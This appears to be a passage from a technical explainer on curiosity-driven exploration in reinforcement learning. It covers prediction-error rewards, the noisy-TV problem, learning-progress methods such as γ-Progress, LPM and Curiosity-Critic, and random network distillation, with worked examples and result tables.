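After 100 steps, the old weights still make up about 37% of the mix. The copy starts out random, so the encoder first learns to represent whatever helps predict random features of the future. The copy slowly absorbs this information and becomes a better target, and predicting it can improve the encoder further. Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the features don't all become identical, and refer to other work for the theory.

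They also divide the reward by its typical size and set below-average rewards to zero, so the agent focuses on what it currently predicts worst. In their main tests, they added this reward to the task's own reward. The table gives the best score during training, averaged over three runs. The last two rows average the scores relative to human players, with each task's score capped at 100%. RND, the soft count from the previous section, predicts a random network's output for the current image.

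| | Human | BYOL-Explore | RND | ICM | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 13,518 | 4,554 | 300 | 160 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 25,176 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 33,131 | 33,150 | 1,419 | 5,705 |
| Ten hard Atari games | 100% | 94% | 78% | 57% | 63% |
| Eight 3-D tasks | 100% | 70% | 14% | 12% | 7% |

BYOL-Explore beat the human average in eight of the ten Atari games, and in all ten when trained on longer sequences. ICM did worse on average than using no bonus. In the eight 3-D tasks, the agent has a first-person view and has to use objects in the right order to reach an apple. Earlier agents had needed human demonstrations to make real progress in these tasks. BYOL-Explore beat the human average in four of them, but scored zero in one that requires remembering earlier cues.

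Predicting only one step ahead, instead of further, lowered the average in the 3-D tasks from 70% to 51%. On Atari, where the screen shows nearly everything, it raised the average slightly, to 98%.

Freezing the slow copy at its random starting weights gave the most puzzling result. The Atari average fell from 94% to 7%, far below the agent with no bonus, although random features had worked well for Burda and colleagues. RND also uses random targets and reached 78%, so they can't be the whole explanation. One possibility is that poor targets also damage the policy's input, because the policy shares its encoder with the world model in BYOL-Explore. In the 3-D tasks, the frozen version scored perfectly on one task that mainly requires moving around, but close to zero on most tasks that require using objects. Guo and colleagues argue that predicting random features leads agents to explore places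 rather than things they can do with objects.

The BYOL-Explore paper limits its claims to fairly deterministic environments. The method has no way to separate unpredictable detail from useful detail, and Jarrett and colleagues list it as vulnerable even to purely random noise.

### Recognising the future

Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, replace prediction with a matching task. Their method, C-TeC, has one encoder for the current state and action, $\phi(s_t,a_t)$, and another for a later state, $\psi(s_f)$. During training, the encoders see a state and action together with many candidate later states, only one of which really followed in the same run. They learn to place the true pair close together and the false pairs far apart. The time gap is random, and in the robot experiments it averages about 100 steps. The reward is the distance that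 remains for a true pair:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \lVert \phi(s_t,a_t) - \psi(s_f) \rVert$$

The agent therefore gets the most reward when the later state is hard to recognise as a result of what it did. Lasting effects, such as an open door, help to pick out the true future, but static that changes at every step doesn't, so training doesn't encourage the encoders to represent it. Unlike training an inverse model, this training can also encourage the encoders to represent a car the agent doesn't control, if the car's present position is informative about later states.

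With perfectly trained encoders, Mohamed and colleagues show that the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{int}}] = H(s_f \mid s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}[\ln p(s_f)]$$

The first term, the entropy, is large when many different futures could follow. The second term is larger when those futures are states the agent has often visited. Suppose an agent has spent equal time in four rooms. An action that always leads to the same room earns 0 + ln(1/4) ≈ −1.39. An action that leads to each room equally often earns more, ln 4 − ln 4 = 0.

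Under this formula, the agent would earn the higher reward every time it used a teleporter that sent it to one of the four rooms at random, no matter how well it understood the teleporter. C-TeC can ignore static, but it still rewards randomness that has lasting effects. Mohamed and colleagues consider it an advantage that C-TeC's reward doesn't fade to zero, unlike those of ICM and RND, which eventually do.

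They tested C-TeC without task rewards on a simulated ant and a simulated humanoid in mazes, a robot arm that could move a cube between bins, and Craftax-Classic, a survival game similar to a 2-D Minecraft. Compared with ICM and RND, it reached more distinct positions in the mazes, moved the cube to more places, and unlocked more achievements in Craftax. Against ETD, a 2025 method that rewards distance in time from earlier states, it did about equally well with the ant, better with the humanoid, worse with the arm, and much better in Crafter, the game that Craftax-Classic reimplements.

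None of these agents saw images. The ant, for instance, observed 29 numbers describing its joints, speeds and position, so the experiments didn't test whether C-TeC can find the relevant part of a camera image full of leaves. The researchers leave learning from pixels to future work. The design also needs care, since merging the two encoders into one network made exploration much worse, and the best distance measure differed between the robots and Craftax.

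### Using the world model's own state

An agent that already has a good world model may not need a separate feature space. DreamerV3, a widely used world model, compresses observations into a latent state that combines a memory of the past with a description of the present. Its training favours latent states that can be predicted from the previous state and action and used to reconstruct the current observation. An autoencoder that encodes each image separately is not trained to make its features predictable.

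*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) uses part of this state, the memory, directly as the feature space. A small network predicts the memory's next value, and the agent's reward is the prediction error. In the paper's comparison of 24 intrinsic rewards, this one improved later task learning more than ICM or C-TeC did. The paper's versions of ICM and C-TeC also started from the memory instead of from images, so the comparison suggests that learning a second set of features adds little once the world model has learned the first.

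## Why do curious agents get stuck on noise?

A better feature space can keep some noise away from the world model, but the model still can't predict the noise that gets through. Write the next observation as $y = \mu + \varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is the average result of the action in that situation and $\varepsilon$ is random variation around it, with variance $\sigma^2$. If the model predicts $\hat{y}$, its expected squared error is

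$$\mathbb{E}[(y-\hat{y})^2] = (\mu-\hat{y})^2 + \sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as the model learns. The second belongs to the environment and never shrinks.

Suppose a model predicts each flip of the fair coin from the first section by averaging the $n$ flips so far. Its expected squared error is $0.25 + 0.25/n$, where 0.25 is the coin's variance and $0.25/n$ is the error from estimating the coin's mean. After one flip the total is 0.5, and half of it comes from estimation. After 100 flips it is 0.2525, and only about 1% comes from estimation. An agent rewarded for prediction error therefore still earns about half its original reward, nearly all of it for noise. Once the agent has learned everything else, the coin gives it the most reward, like the noise room in the first section.

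Getting stuck on noise is called the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment about an agent in a maze with a television. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes a version where the agent has a remote control that switches to a random channel. The agent eventually sees every show, so no picture is novel, but it still can't predict which one comes next.

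For some agents, the reward is the negative log-probability that the model gave to the outcome, instead of a squared error. Burda and colleagues point out that even with a perfect model, the average reward equals the entropy of the transition. That is 1 bit for a coin flip and about 2.6 bits for a die roll, so an agent with a perfect model of both would choose the die.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that perfect planning doesn't help either. In their example, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two options. It can find out whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the machine's display stays off, or it can keep the display on and watch random digits and colours generated by a rule it already knows. Every policy that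 maximises the reward for surprise keeps the display on, whatever the discount factor. A count-based bonus can fail in the same way over a long enough run, because the display produces a greater variety of observations.

### Four causes of error

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four reasons why a prediction error can be high:

1. The model has seen too few similar examples.
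2. The outcome is random.
3. The model lacks necessary information, or is too limited to represent the answer.
4. The training process fails to find the best predictions that the model could make.

Only the first cause should earn a reward, because it is the only one for which a high error shows that the agent needs more experience. In a blog post about the same work, OpenAI leaves out the fourth and attributes the noisy-TV problem to the second and third.

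The third cause is missing information, which can prevent an agent from learning to predict part of the world even when nothing is random. Models that are too weak, mentioned in the first section, have the same effect. For example, a door might open only when a switch in another room is on. If something keeps flipping the switch out of the agent's sight, the door looks random to the agent, even if the switch follows a strict timetable.

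### Agents that got stuck

Burda and colleagues didn't see the problem in their experiments on games, so they built a test with a TV. The agent started in a 3-D maze of nine rooms and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the furthest room. Without curiosity it never found the goal, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. Adding a TV and an action that changed its channel drastically slowed learning with both random and inverse-dynamics features, though some agents did eventually learn to reach the goal consistently.

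Curious agents can also get stuck on noise in ordinary games if the controls are slightly unreliable. Researchers often train Atari agents with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This stops agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent in Montezuma's Revenge for the error of its forward model. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms, because sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether one more step near the boundary would take it across. It averaged 400 points, against 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity bonus. The researchers saw similar behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall!.

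A small chance of a repeated action matters so much because crossing the boundary changes the whole screen. Suppose the agent crosses with probability 0.9, and 1,000 pixels are white in one room and black in the other. The best possible prediction still has an expected squared error of 0.9 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 90 on every attempt. Picking up the key in the previous section's example earned 10, and only until the model had learned what happens. (The agent in the experiment predicted random features rather than pixels, but the argument is the same.)

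*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) reports a trap that the researchers hadn't built deliberately. They tested ICM in randomly generated 3-D mazes where the standard controls include a "fire" action, and the agent learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. Savinov and Lillicrap describe this as tagging walls with a laser-like gadget. They note that the result should be predictable in theory, but that predicting it apparently requires more knowledge of physics than the agent can learn. That would make it an example of the third cause, which doesn't require true randomness.

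In a version of the maze without any task reward, ICM explored much less than the same learner without a curiosity bonus, scoring 72 against 191 on a measure of the area covered. When the experimenters removed the fire action, ICM still scored only 87, against 217 without the bonus. With that trap gone, the agent tended to stay near walls with varied textures, perhaps because small movements change the view most when a wall is close.

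Even a motionless world can keep surprising a model with a poor memory. In tests reported in *Remember to be Curious* (2026), which used static 3-D scans of buildings, ICM agents ended up spinning in place or stuck against obstacles. Agents explored far better when the world model was a 3-D reconstruction that retained everything seen during the episode. When the reconstruction was limited to the last 64 images, the agents stayed in one area. A corridor that has dropped out of the model's memory is surprising again, so an agent can collect the same reward repeatedly by going in circles. Comparing the full reconstruction with the limited one is more informative than comparing it with ICM, because it differs from ICM in many other ways, including its use of depth images during training.

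### When the agent causes the noise

Inverse-dynamics features may keep noise that the agent causes, because that noise helps identify the action. If the agent has a remote control that switches a TV to a random channel, the inverse model can detect a button press by comparing the encodings of two successive images, but only if different channels have different encodings. Training therefore pushes the encoder to represent the channel. The forward model cannot predict the next channel, so it keeps making errors and the agent keeps earning rewards for pressing the button.

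Hou and colleagues measured how much noise reduces exploration in MountainCar, a simple control task in which a car has to get out of a valley. They added an action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. An agent with inverse-dynamics features covered 91% of the possible states without this action and 13% with it.

### Predicting the noise and subtracting it

If an agent can't filter out the noise, it can try to estimate how large the noise is. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, give the world model two outputs for each pixel: a prediction $\hat{s}$ of its value and a prediction $\hat{\sigma}^2$ of the variance around that value. Training minimises

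$$\frac{(s-\hat{s})^2}{2\hat{\sigma}^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\ln\hat{\sigma}^2$$

Raising $\hat{\sigma}^2$ makes the first term smaller and the second larger. With $\lambda = 1$, the best compromise is to set $\hat{\sigma}^2$ to the average squared error in that situation. The agent's reward is then the average over all pixels of

$$(s-\hat{s})^2 - \eta\,\hat{\sigma}^2$$

For the coin, both the squared error and the predicted variance settle at 0.25, so with $\eta = 1$ the reward falls to zero.

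The method assumes that $\hat{\sigma}^2$ reflects only randomness, and that the randomness is roughly Gaussian. The loss doesn't guarantee this because it contains only the total error. The predicted variance can therefore also absorb error that comes from ignorance, and the agent then loses its reward for going where it has most to learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may be imperfect and that the variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar territory, where an explorer needs them. The method should also keep the agent from getting stuck on results that aren't random but are too hard for the model to predict, since it treats any lasting error as noise, but the agent then gives up on learning them.

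The tests on Mario and Space Invaders used $\eta = 2$ as the weight on the subtracted variance estimate. Once that estimate is accurate, a noisy transition gives an average reward of $\sigma^2 - 2\sigma^2 = -\sigma^2$. This penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid noise altogether, even if there is something to learn nearby.

In those two games, the agents had no task reward, and the experimenters added an action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. With this action, variance subtraction did better than plain pixel error, inverse-dynamics features and RND (which OpenAI had described as immune to the noisy-TV problem). Without it, inverse-dynamics features and RND did better than both variance subtraction and plain pixel error. Another test used a grid world of four or six rooms, where an otherwise useless action scrambled about half of the observation. The plain prediction-error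 agent visited far fewer states than it did without that action, while the variance-subtracting agent was almost unaffected.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a natural trap in Bank Heist, an Atari game where the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks. Leaving a maze and coming back puts the banks in new random places. An agent with inverse-dynamics features kept leaving and re-entering mazes while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it couldn't predict either. Its score went up because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze. With variance subtraction, the agent covered more of the maze but scored badly.

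Later tests by Hou and colleagues were less favourable to variance subtraction. In MountainCar, it covered only 33% of the states when there was no noise and 13% when there was. In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, some of them random, its reward took about 400 training steps to fade for both kinds of pair, and until then it differed between random and predictable pairs. A reward based on learning progress took about 150 steps. Hou and colleagues were promoting the learning-progress method, and the MountainCar result comes from five runs, but slow learning of the variance is a plausible weakness, because noise can still trap the agent until the estimate is good.

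### Judging a prediction in hindsight

*Curiosity in Hindsight* avoids estimating the size of the noise by checking whether the agent can explain results after they happen. Suppose an agent bets that a die will land on six and loses. It couldn't have predicted the loss, but given that the die landed on 4, the loss follows from the rules. If the agent can explain every result this way, it already understands the game and has nothing more to learn from betting.

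Jarrett and colleagues turn this into a reward with three networks. After each step, a generator looks at the state, the action and what actually happened, and produces a list of numbers $z$ that should contain only the unpredictable part (the roll of the die). A reconstructor then tries to work out the next state from the old state, the action and $z$. The reward is roughly

$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{c}\,\lVert s_{t+1} - f(s_t,a_t,z)\rVert^2 + \ln\frac{p(z \mid s_t,a_t)}{p(z)}$$

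where $f$ is the reconstructor and $c$ sets the balance between the terms. The first term pushes $z$ to contain everything the model can't predict. On its own it would fail, because $z$ could simply be a copy of the next state, and then every reconstruction would be perfect and nothing would earn a reward.

The second term prevents this by penalising the generator if $z$ depends on the state or action. In the dice game, $z$ can't be "lost", because a bet on a six loses more often than a bet on an odd number, so "lost" carries information about the bet. It can be the number rolled, which doesn't depend on the bet. The reconstructor then has to learn how bets and rolls produce results. In practice, a third network, the critic, estimates the second term by trying to match each $z$ to the state and action it came from.

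Jarrett and colleagues prove that, for a small enough $c$, this reward is at least as large as the gap between the true dynamics and the agent's model, and that it reaches zero when training is complete. Ordinary prediction error is also at least as large as this gap, but in a random environment it always remains larger. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the true dynamics and the right $z$, so it does not cover the third cause of error. It also uses the exact second term, which the critic only estimates. The estimate is generally too low and becomes exact only with a perfect critic and unlimited comparison examples.

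The tests compared BYOL-Explore, the method from the previous section, with a version that added hindsight. In a small maze without task rewards, the agent had to get past four moving blocks. Both versions managed this when nothing was random. When the blocks moved randomly, BYOL-Explore rarely got beyond the first two. When the action of doing nothing filled the view with random pixels, BYOL-Explore kept choosing that action endlessly. The hindsight version explored the whole maze in both cases.

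Hindsight also raised the score in Bank Heist, but that is weak evidence of better exploration because Mavor-Parker and colleagues' agent scored well there by being stuck. The result in Montezuma's Revenge is more convincing because it is measured by the number of rooms found. With sticky actions and no game reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while the hindsight version found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well. Hindsight also helped in most of the ten hard Atari games with sticky actions, though Jarrett and colleagues ran each of those only once.

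## Can an agent be rewarded for learning instead of for error?

In his second 1991 paper, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for the decrease in its prediction error instead of for the error itself. Noise keeps the error high, so in principle the agent gets no reward for observing it.

This fall is called learning progress. Write $e_t(\theta)$ for the error that a world model with parameters $\theta$ makes on the transition at step $t$. If training on that transition changes the parameters from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, the simplest version of the reward is

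$$r_{\text{int}} = e_t(\theta_t) - e_t(\theta_{t+1})$$

In the three-room example from the first section, the first visit to the learnable room cuts the error from 8 to 4 and earns a reward of 4. The next two visits earn 2 and 1. The noise room earns 0 because its error is 5 before and after every visit. The mastered room also earns 0. The agent therefore stays in the learnable room until it has almost nothing left to learn there.

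The weight $\beta$ also becomes useful, because raising it now leads to more learning while the noise room still gives no reward. Suppose again that a task gives a reward of 3 for each visit to the mastered room. With $\beta = 1$, the agent visits the learnable room once, for a reward of 4, and then turns to the task because a second visit would earn only 2. With $\beta = 2$, it visits the learnable room twice before turning to the task.

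Schmidhuber's own system was less direct. A separate confidence module learned to estimate the world model's typical error in each situation, and the agent's reward was the change in that estimate after each new experience. In a test world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others deterministic, the model's error on the deterministic ones fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

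### Compression progress

Schmidhuber later generalised the idea in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). A model that predicts data well can be used to store it in fewer bits, by giving shorter codes to likelier events. The agent keeps its whole history, looks for shorter ways to encode it, and is rewarded by the number of bits each improvement saves.

Suppose an agent has recorded 1,000 binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1. Storing each digit separately takes 1,000 bits. If the agent notices the pattern and uses it to describe the whole record in 30 bits, its reward is the 970 bits saved. A record of 1,000 fair coin flips takes about 1,000 bits however long the agent studies it, so the agent earns no reward. An agent that sits in the dark also earns none, because its record is already as short as it can be.

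The reward covers the agent's whole history, so the agent can earn it for a discovery that concerns only old observations. Schmidhuber's example is Newton's law of gravity, a short rule that compresses many records of falling objects. He also uses compression progress to explain art, music and jokes, which is much more speculative. In practice, an agent with a long history can't re-encode all of it after every small improvement, because that would take too much computation.

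### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) addresses a different problem, faced by a robot that can do several things. Suppose the robot's prediction error is about 10 when it tries to grip objects and about 2 when it looks around. If it is rewarded for any drop in error from one moment to the next, switching from gripping to looking gives it a reward of 8, although it has learned nothing. To measure progress properly, it has to compare its errors in similar situations, and nobody has told it which situations are similar.

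Their method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, works this out as it goes:

1. The robot stores every experience as a list of sensor readings, the action it took and the result. At first, all experiences belong to one region.
2. When a region holds more than a set number of experiences (about 250), the robot splits it in two. It picks one sensor or action variable and a cutting value, so that the results within each half vary as little as possible.
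3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors.
4. The progress in a region is the fall in its smoothed error. The robot averages roughly the last 25 errors and compares this with the same average from 15 experiences earlier.
5. The robot usually picks the action whose region has shown the most progress recently, and sometimes acts at random.

Oudeyer and colleagues first tested this on a simulated robot with two wheels and a loudspeaker. The robot had to predict its distance to a toy. One range of sound frequencies made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was easy to predict. Another made the toy stand still, so the distance depended on the wheel speeds. A third made the toy move at random. The robot concentrated first on the sounds that made the toy jump to it, then on those that kept it still, and largely avoided the sounds that made it move at random.

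The curious robot learned the wheel-dependent part about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random, and slightly more accurately. But the random robot was ahead for about the first 3,000 actions, because the curious one was still practising the easy part.

The better-known experiment put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with toys. It could turn its head, bite and swipe with a leg ("bash"). Three sensors told it whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. In the run that the paper describes in detail, the robot went through these stages:

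- It acted at random.
- It mostly looked around.
- It bit in all directions, usually at nothing.
- It bashed in all directions, again without aiming at the toys.
- It looked around one of the objects, which kept entering and leaving its view.
- It bit the toy that it could bite.
- It bashed the toy that it could bash.

Each run on the real robot took hours, so the researchers trained a simulator on several thousand of the robot's actions and ran 200 more experiments in it. Every simulated run included a period of regular successful biting, and 78% included one of successful bashing. The full sequence, from looking to unaimed actions and then aimed ones, appeared in 34%.

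The design did a lot to produce this order, although nobody programmed it. Looking has two adjustable parameters, biting has three and bashing has four, and the skills tended to appear in that order. The researchers also supplied the three movements ready-made and waited for the toys to stop moving after each action. The experiment shows that learning progress can order a small set of skills from easy to hard, but not that a robot would invent skills of its own.

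### Why progress is hard to measure

The simple formula is flawed because it tests the updated model on the same result that the model has just trained on. The example of the three rooms doesn't show this flaw. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for a coin flip, the result is 1, and the model moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards it, to 0.55. Its error on that flip falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so the agent gets a reward of 0.05. Every later flip also gives a reward of a tenth of the error. Since the reward is always a fixed fraction of the prediction error, the agent can get stuck on noise as before. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that the formula fails completely for a learner that memorises each result at once, because its error afterwards is zero and the entire original error counts as progress.

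Testing on fresh results avoids this, but the differences in error are noisy. If the error in the noise room varies between 3 and 7, two successive visits can differ by 4, which equals the largest reward for a visit to the learnable room. Averaging removes most of these chance differences but takes time. With the settings above, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity needs about 40 experiences in a region for a full comparison.

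Rewarding progress is also difficult when learning is slow. A large neural network may improve so little with each update that random fluctuations hide the fall in error. Comparing the model with a much older version gives a clearer signal, but it also keeps rewarding the agent after progress has stopped. And if a skill needs a thousand attempts before the error starts to fall, an agent rewarded for progress has no reason to make them.

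An agent rewarded for learning can also be rewarded for relearning what it has forgotten. While a network trains in one room, it may get worse at predicting another. If the error in the learnable room rises from 1 back to 4 while the agent is away, the next two visits again give rewards of 2 and 1. If training in each of two rooms worsens predictions in the other, the agent could collect rewards forever by alternating between them. Oudeyer and colleagues gave each region its own predictor partly to avoid such forgetting.

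Errors can also rise because the world has changed. Ordinary learning progress is then negative, which drives the agent away from a place where it has something to learn. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, propose using the size of the change in error, whether it rises or falls. That would help in a changed room, but it would also reward random fluctuations in error unless the agent averages them out first.

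### γ-Progress

The choice of the older model is the main design question in Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*. Earlier methods compared the current network with a saved copy from a fixed number of updates ago, which meant keeping every copy in between. Kim and colleagues found more than three copies impractical. They instead keep a single slow copy and update it as BYOL-Explore does:

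$$\theta_{\text{old}} \leftarrow \gamma\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

The reward, γ-Progress, is the slow copy's error minus the current model's error. All their experiments use $\gamma = 0.9995$, so the original weights still make up 37% of the slow copy after 2,000 updates. The reward can therefore compare the current model with much older weights using only one extra network.

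In the tests, the agent stood in the middle of a virtual room and could only turn. The spheres in each quarter of the room stood still, moved back and forth, wandered at random, or followed more complex rules, such as chasing each other, or hiding when the agent looked at them and then peeking out. A "mixed" room had one quarter of each kind, and a "noisy" room had three quarters of random movement and one of complex behaviour. The scores below compare each method's final accuracy with that of an agent that turned at random, averaged over eight complex behaviours. A score of 2 means roughly half the error.

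| Reward | Mixed room | Noisy room | Behaviours for which the agent fixated on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.8 | 13.8 | 0 of 8 |
| Progress over one update | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0 of 8 |
| RND | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4 of 8 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.6 | 0.8 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.6 | 0.6 | 8 of 8 |

Rewarding the agent for progress over one update didn't trap it on noise, but for seven of the eight behaviours the agent was about as indifferent as one that turned at random. The old and new models were often too similar to give a useful signal, which supports the argument about slow learning.

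The researchers made learning easier by giving the agent the positions of the objects in view instead of images, and by building information about which spheres affected each other into its world model. A model without this built-in information failed to learn well. The ensemble had only three models, which may have put disagreement at a disadvantage. The learning curves show the best five of ten runs.

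### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues don't keep an old world model at all. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), trains a second network, $g$, to predict how large the previous version's error would typically have been for a given observation and action. The reward is

$$r_{\text{int}} = g(o_t, a_t) - \ln \text{MSE}_t$$

where $\text{MSE}_t$ is the current model's mean squared error on the new observation and $g$ estimates the logarithm of the previous version's error. Because $g$ learns an average over many experiences, one lucky or unlucky result in the past has little effect on it.

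With the logarithm, the agent's reward depends on the proportion of the error it removes. Reducing the error from 8 to 4 gives a reward of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and so does reducing it from 0.0002 to 0.0001. The agent could therefore keep being rewarded for improvements too small to matter.

Hou and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the reward is at least a constant multiple of the information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. This bound still allows a large reward for a small gain, so it doesn't establish that the reward is a "monotone indicator" of information gain, as they describe it. The analysis also assumes that noise has the same bell-shaped distribution everywhere, which is false in a room with one noisy television.

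In a 3-D maze with 2,176 places to visit, LPM reached an average of 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing still replaced the view with a random photograph. No other method did better in either case. Without noise, ETD, the method described earlier that rewards distance in time, did best with 1,276.

In MountainCar, LPM explored less than four of the six other methods when there was no noisy action. It covered 77% of the states, while the ensemble covered 91%. With the noisy action, LPM covered 67% and the ensemble 61%, a small difference given that each method had only five runs. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, compared with about 50 million for RND.

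### Curiosity-Critic

γ-Progress and LPM measure progress only on the current experience, though a good world model should be accurate on everything the agent has seen. Bhaskara and Wang therefore start from the fall in error over the agent's whole history. After the update at step $t$, the ideal reward is

$$R_t = \sum_{i=0}^{t} \big[e_i(\theta_t) - e_i(\theta_{t+1})\big]$$

Computing this directly would mean testing the model on every past transition after every update. The sum over a whole training run is much simpler. Take one transition, which the agent experienced at step $i$, and add up its contributions until training ends at step $T$:

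$$[e_i(\theta_i) - e_i(\theta_{i+1})] + [e_i(\theta_{i+1}) - e_i(\theta_{i+2})] + \dots + [e_i(\theta_T) - e_i(\theta_{T+1})]$$

Every term in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the first and last remain, so the transition contributes $e_i(\theta_i) - e_i(\theta_{T+1})$, its error when the agent experienced it minus its error at the end of training. The agent can earn this amount at step $i$, and its total reward will be the same. (This is exact only if later rewards count as much as immediate ones.)

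The agent doesn't know the final error in advance. Bhaskara and Wang replace it with the average error that a fully trained model would still make, and train a small network, the critic, to estimate that. The reward becomes

$$r_{\text{int}} = e_t(\theta_t) - \text{critic}(s_t, a_t)$$

With a perfect critic, the agent receives rewards of 8, 4, 2 and 1 in the learnable room, the same as under Schmidhuber's original reward, but 5 − 5 = 0 in the noise room.

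The two 1991 rewards follow from different guesses about the final error. If the guess is zero, as it would be for a powerful enough model in a deterministic world, the reward is the raw prediction error. If the guess is the error just after one update, the reward is the simple form of learning progress. Schmidhuber's actual system, which has a confidence module, fits the second case only loosely.

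The critic can't observe the final error either. It trains on the error just after each update, which approaches the final error only as the world model finishes learning. When the model learns a transition slowly, one update hardly changes the error, so an accurate critic would subtract nearly all of it, as if it were noise. The substitution also loses part of the original aim, because a fixed noise level doesn't reflect how much the model forgets by the end.

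Bhaskara and Wang tested the reward on a 30-by-30 grid in which each cell showed a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half kept the same pattern throughout, while each cell in the right half showed a random pattern on every visit. The table gives the model's average error on the left half after 35,000 steps, over five runs, and the share of the last 5,000 steps that the agent spent there.

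| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |
| RND on the pattern | 6.84 | 1% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 59% |
| Progress over one update | 2.94 | 32% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 43% |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 | 53% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 71% |
| Curiosity-Critic given the true noise level | 1.74 | 95% |

The critic's estimate of the noise in the random cells was within 5% of the true level after about 400 steps, long before the world model had learned the left half. An agent rewarded for progress over one update did worse than one that moved randomly, as the coin example suggests.

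Bhaskara and Wang attribute the visit-counting agent's high error to time wasted on random cells, but the random walker spent even less time in the learnable half and ended with less than half as much error. Something else must have hurt the counting agent, perhaps the order in which it visited the cells.

Bhaskara and Wang call the grid "deliberately a toy". It has no walls, so a random walk reaches the learnable half easily, and the model only has to predict the pattern in the agent's current cell, not the result of an action. They left out ensembles to compare only rewards that need a single world model. The test shows that subtracting a learned noise level can work when the noise stays in a fixed place on a map. Nobody has yet shown that the critic learns fast enough when the agent sees camera images and the noise can appear anywhere.

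### Evidence from people

People seem to track their own progress when they choose what to learn. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), participants chose freely among several learning activities. They used their success rate to avoid tasks that were too easy, but the models that best fit their choices also included learning progress.

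Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, separated the decision to leave an environment from the decision about where to go next. Participants explored environments with noisy but learnable sequences of events. They were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making more learning progress there. When they left, both the progress they expected to make and how new an environment looked influenced where they went next.

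Children show a similar pattern. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, had 102 four-year-olds guess where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. The children preferred characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress, and those with a stronger preference for progress also learned better. This last link is a correlation, so good learners may just find progress more rewarding.

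## How does random network distillation work, and how much does it help?

An agent that rewards itself for learning progress has to compare its current errors with older ones, which takes time and usually an extra model. Random network distillation (RND) still uses plain prediction error as the reward, but changes what the agent predicts. Burda and colleagues have the agent predict a fixed random network's output for the current image, so the correct answer never depends on chance.

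The method has four steps:

1. Before training starts, the experimenters create a target network $f$ with random weights. It turns any observation into a list of numbers, and its weights never change.
2. They create a second network, the predictor $\hat f$, whose weights can change.
3. After each action, both networks process the new observation $x_{t+1}$, and the agent's reward is the squared distance between their outputs:

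$$r_{\text{int}} = \lVert \hat f(x_{t+1}) - f(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

4. The predictor trains on the observations that the agent has collected, which brings its outputs closer to the target's.

Distillation means training one network to copy another. The predictor isn't a world model, because it doesn't take the agent's actions as input and predicts nothing about the future. The target's numbers have no meaning, but the same image always produces the same numbers, and a predictor with the target's architecture could in principle compute them. This removes randomness and a model's lack of information or capacity, two of the four causes of error from the section on noise.

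### Why the error falls with familiarity

Suppose an observation consists of two numbers, $(a, b)$, and the target network computes $2a - b$. The predictor has the same form, with both weights starting at zero. So far, the agent has only visited places where $b = 0$. Training on these observations moves the predictor's first weight to 2 but leaves the second at 0. At $(1, 0)$ the squared error is therefore 0. At $(1, 1)$ the predictor outputs 2 and the target outputs 1, so the squared error, which is the agent's reward for going there, is 1.

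The method can also fail in this example. Once the agent has seen $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the predictor can get both weights right, and then its error is zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never been near. Burda and colleagues tested for this problem using handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many images of zeros and a varying number of images of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that other digit. The error fell as the number of training examples rose, so the predictor hadn't learned to copy the target on every image.

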